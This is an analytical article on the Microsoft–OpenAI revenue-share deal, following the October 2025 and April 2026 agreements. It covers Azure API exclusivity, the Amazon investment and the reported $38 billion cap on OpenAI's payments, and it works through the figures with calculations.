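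The Information's starting figure, "just under 20%" for 2025, suggests that OpenAI was forecasting its gross share. In the audited accounts for 2025, 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue excluding the $303 million from Microsoft is about 19.5 percent of total revenue. Also subtracting that $303 million from OpenAI's payment to Microsoft would lower the figure to about 17 percent, which fits less well.

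The plan is hard to value without knowing the rates in both directions. In the earlier invented example, OpenAI makes $1,000 in sales and Microsoft sells $200 of products that count towards its own payment. At 20 percent each way, OpenAI pays a net $160. If only OpenAI's rate falls to 8 percent, it owes $80, Microsoft still owes $40, and the net payment drops by three quarters, to $40. If both rates fall to 8 percent, the net payment is $64.

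### The October 2025 agreement

On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that under the new agreement the revenue share would remain until an expert panel verified artificial general intelligence (AGI), "though payments will be made over a longer period of time". OpenAI did not say how much longer, and it did not announce a lower percentage when it signed the agreement.

AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but the contract has its own definition. In a history of the AGI clause, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a report that linked AGI to about $100 billion of profits, the amount due to OpenAI's early investors, including Microsoft. Under the October terms, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but this would end the revenue share only if the panel agreed.

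Accounts of the end date differ. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* reports that OpenAI will pay 20 percent through 2032. On an investor call the day after the announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the revenue share and Azure's API exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030" (Microsoft, 2025). He mentioned 2032 only for Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products. Nadella's account is the better evidence, and it fits the announcement if OpenAI owes a share of its sales through 2030 but may pay some of the money later.

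Microsoft got roughly the stake that The Decoder had described. It held 32.5 percent of OpenAI's for-profit business before counting recent funding rounds, and about 27 percent after them. It also backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI got more time to pay instead of the lower rate it had forecast.

OpenAI referred only to "the revenue share agreement", without saying which company paid. Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI must have remained in place, because the companies announced its end six months later. The November 2025 leak came two weeks after the companies signed the deal, so it could not have influenced the terms, though it could help readers judge them.

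### How exclusivity affected the payment

Under the October agreement, Azure kept its exclusive right to OpenAI's API until AGI, except that OpenAI could sell API access on any cloud to US national security customers. OpenAI could also put its other products on any cloud.

Exclusivity raised OpenAI's income from Microsoft but reduced its sales elsewhere. OpenAI earned something whether a customer bought its models from Microsoft or from OpenAI itself. But a bank that kept its data with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, might use a competitor's model there, and OpenAI would earn nothing. Microsoft's payment did not make up for such losses, which would have grown as competitors' models improved.

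The Information reported in May 2026 that Microsoft "fought hard to preserve" the exclusive right. Even so, over three years businesses bought more access to the models from OpenAI than from Microsoft, which shared revenue from its sales with OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had good reason to want more places to sell. According to the Vietnamese site index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April 2026 memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among businesses.

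### Amazon and the February 2026 statement

In February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with Amazon that came close to the limits of Azure's exclusivity. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). AWS would also become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

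The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the terms between them had not changed. The share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft would therefore also apply to revenue from the Amazon deal. The statement did not mention Microsoft's payments to OpenAI.

The two companies also described Azure as the exclusive provider of "stateless" APIs. A stateless API keeps no memory of earlier requests, so the customer's software has to resend any background each time. In October, OpenAI had described Azure's API exclusivity without that limit. The narrower wording may have allowed Amazon to sell systems that retain memory of earlier work, which a team of agents would need. But the ordinary API stayed on Azure, and any stateless requests that came through Amazon would have to run there too.

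Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Amazon was now a major investor in OpenAI and wanted to sell its models, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft prevented OpenAI from selling them freely.

### The April 2026 agreement

The companies removed that restriction on 27 April, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced the following changes.

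| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-to-Microsoft share | Continues until AGI or through 2030 | Continues through 2030 at the same percentage, regardless of AGI, up to a cap |
| Microsoft-to-OpenAI share | Continues, though OpenAI did not mention it separately | Ends |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
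| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | On any cloud |

The announcement did not include the percentage, but a source told CNBC that it was still 20 percent, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI therefore got a limit on total payments instead of the cut to 8 or 10 percent that it had described to investors.

Microsoft also remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products will appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.

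For Microsoft, the new licence resembles what the October agreement would have given it after AGI. Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity at that point but kept its rights to the models through 2032. If "the revenue share agreement" covered payments in both directions, Microsoft would also have stopped paying OpenAI. The April agreement brought those changes forward. The main difference is that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have stopped after AGI but now continue through 2030 even if OpenAI reaches it.

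### The $38 billion cap

Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish the amount of the cap. Two weeks after the announcement, The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions. The reported cap is separate from OpenAI's earlier contract to buy computing from AWS, which was also worth $38 billion.

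The Information calculated that, without a cap, OpenAI could have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 if it met its long-term revenue goals. Subtracting the $38 billion cap gives the reported saving of $97 billion. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), summarising the report, adds that OpenAI would probably reach the cap in 2028.

The saving depends heavily on OpenAI's growth. At a rate of 20 percent, OpenAI reaches $38 billion once its revenue adds up to $190 billion. For any larger total R, in billions of dollars,

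saving = 0.2R − 38.

| OpenAI's total revenue through 2030 | Owed without a cap | Saving from the cap |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $190 billion or less | $38 billion or less | None |
| $300 billion | $60 billion | $22 billion |
| $675 billion, the total implied by The Information's figures | $135 billion | $97 billion |

These calculations assume that the cap and the $135 billion cover the same period. It is unclear whether payments OpenAI made before April 2026 count towards the cap.

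Paying $38 billion on $675 billion of revenue is an average rate of 5.6 percent. That looks better for OpenAI than its 2025 plan, under which the rate would not have fallen to 8 percent until the end of the decade. The reported saving also rose from more than $50 billion to $97 billion, but OpenAI may have raised its revenue goals, so better terms may explain only part of the increase.

PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) treats the cap as essential to OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. PitchBook argues that without the cap, OpenAI could not bring in as much cash as it spends before its infrastructure commitments peak. The analysis uses the same $38 billion figure, so it does not independently confirm the amount. PitchBook also notes that the companies have not disclosed what happens to the revenue share after 2030.

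### What each company gained

Microsoft now keeps everything it earns from reselling OpenAI's models. On an investor call two days after the announcement (Microsoft, 2026), Nadella said that Microsoft had a frontier model "royalty free" until 2032 and planned to "exploit it". The chief financial officer, Amy Hood, linked "royalty free" to "the elimination of our rev share to them".

Their remarks also make the old disagreement about Bing and Copilot less important for the future, because Microsoft apparently now owes OpenAI no royalty on any product the share may have covered.

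Hood also called the predictability of OpenAI's payments through 2030 "a real positive". Microsoft no longer risks losing them if a panel decides that OpenAI has built AGI. In exchange, Microsoft accepted a limit on the total.

The April agreement increases OpenAI's net payments at first, because OpenAI owes Microsoft the same percentage as before but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share in return. If both companies had paid the full 20 percent in 2025, OpenAI's net payment would have been about $2.25 billion. Under the April terms, it would have been about $2.55 billion. The cap reduces what OpenAI owes only after OpenAI reaches it.

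OpenAI's lost income is still small compared with the possible saving. If Microsoft had kept paying $303 million a year, its payments for 2026 to 2030 would have totalled about $1.5 billion. If they had grown by 50 percent a year, roughly their growth from 2024 to 2025, the total would have been about $6 billion. The cap on OpenAI's own payments would make up for the smaller loss if OpenAI's revenue over those years came to about $198 billion, and for the larger loss if it came to $220 billion. If OpenAI grows much more slowly than it hopes, it will have given up Microsoft's payments without saving anything on the payments it makes to Microsoft.

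OpenAI can also replace the lost income with sales on other clouds. Suppose Amazon resells OpenAI's models and pays OpenAI 20 percent of each sale, a rate invented for illustration. On a $100 sale, OpenAI would receive $20, owe Microsoft $4, and keep $16. Amazon would have to sell about $1.9 billion of access a year to replace $303 million from Microsoft. OpenAI would need fewer sales if it sold directly to customers and only rented Amazon's servers, because it would keep $80 of each $100 after Microsoft's share and before inference costs.

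### Was the payment the price of exclusivity?

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the April agreement as a trade in which Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share "in exchange for ending that exclusivity". The timing supports this, since the payments and the exclusivity ended on the same day. The trade also makes commercial sense, because Microsoft gave up a protected market and could reasonably ask to pay less for what it still had.

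Even so, Microsoft may have been paying for the use of OpenAI's technology all along, rather than for exclusivity, and OpenAI may have given up that royalty in 2026 to win the freedom to sell elsewhere. Nadella's and Hood's remarks fit this reading better, because they described the result as free access to OpenAI's intellectual property. The payment formula also fits a royalty, because Microsoft owed a percentage of its sales and so would have owed almost nothing for an exclusive right if it had barely used it.

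However, the two explanations overlap. A company usually pays more for an exclusive licence than for a non-exclusive one, so part of the 20 percent may have reflected exclusivity. Losing exclusivity would explain a lower rate, but not necessarily a rate of zero. Something else in the agreement probably helped bring it to zero, and the cap is an obvious candidate. Microsoft gave up as much as $97 billion of future income, so it had a strong reason to ask for concessions in return.

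In their announcement, the companies listed the end of exclusivity, the end of Microsoft's payments and the cap as separate terms, without connecting them. The marketing news site PPC Land noted that neither company has said explicitly why Microsoft's payments ended.

Both companies also had reasons to loosen the partnership that were largely unrelated to the revenue share. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a known limit on what it owed Microsoft would make the company easier to present to investors. Microsoft was already selling competitors' models, and Nadella said on the April call that the number of customers using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Microsoft had doubled in a quarter. Wes Miller, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thought the agreement might also distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in its customers. Any of these reasons could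 have persuaded Microsoft to give up exclusivity, and the roughly $300 million it paid each year may have been a minor part of the bargain.
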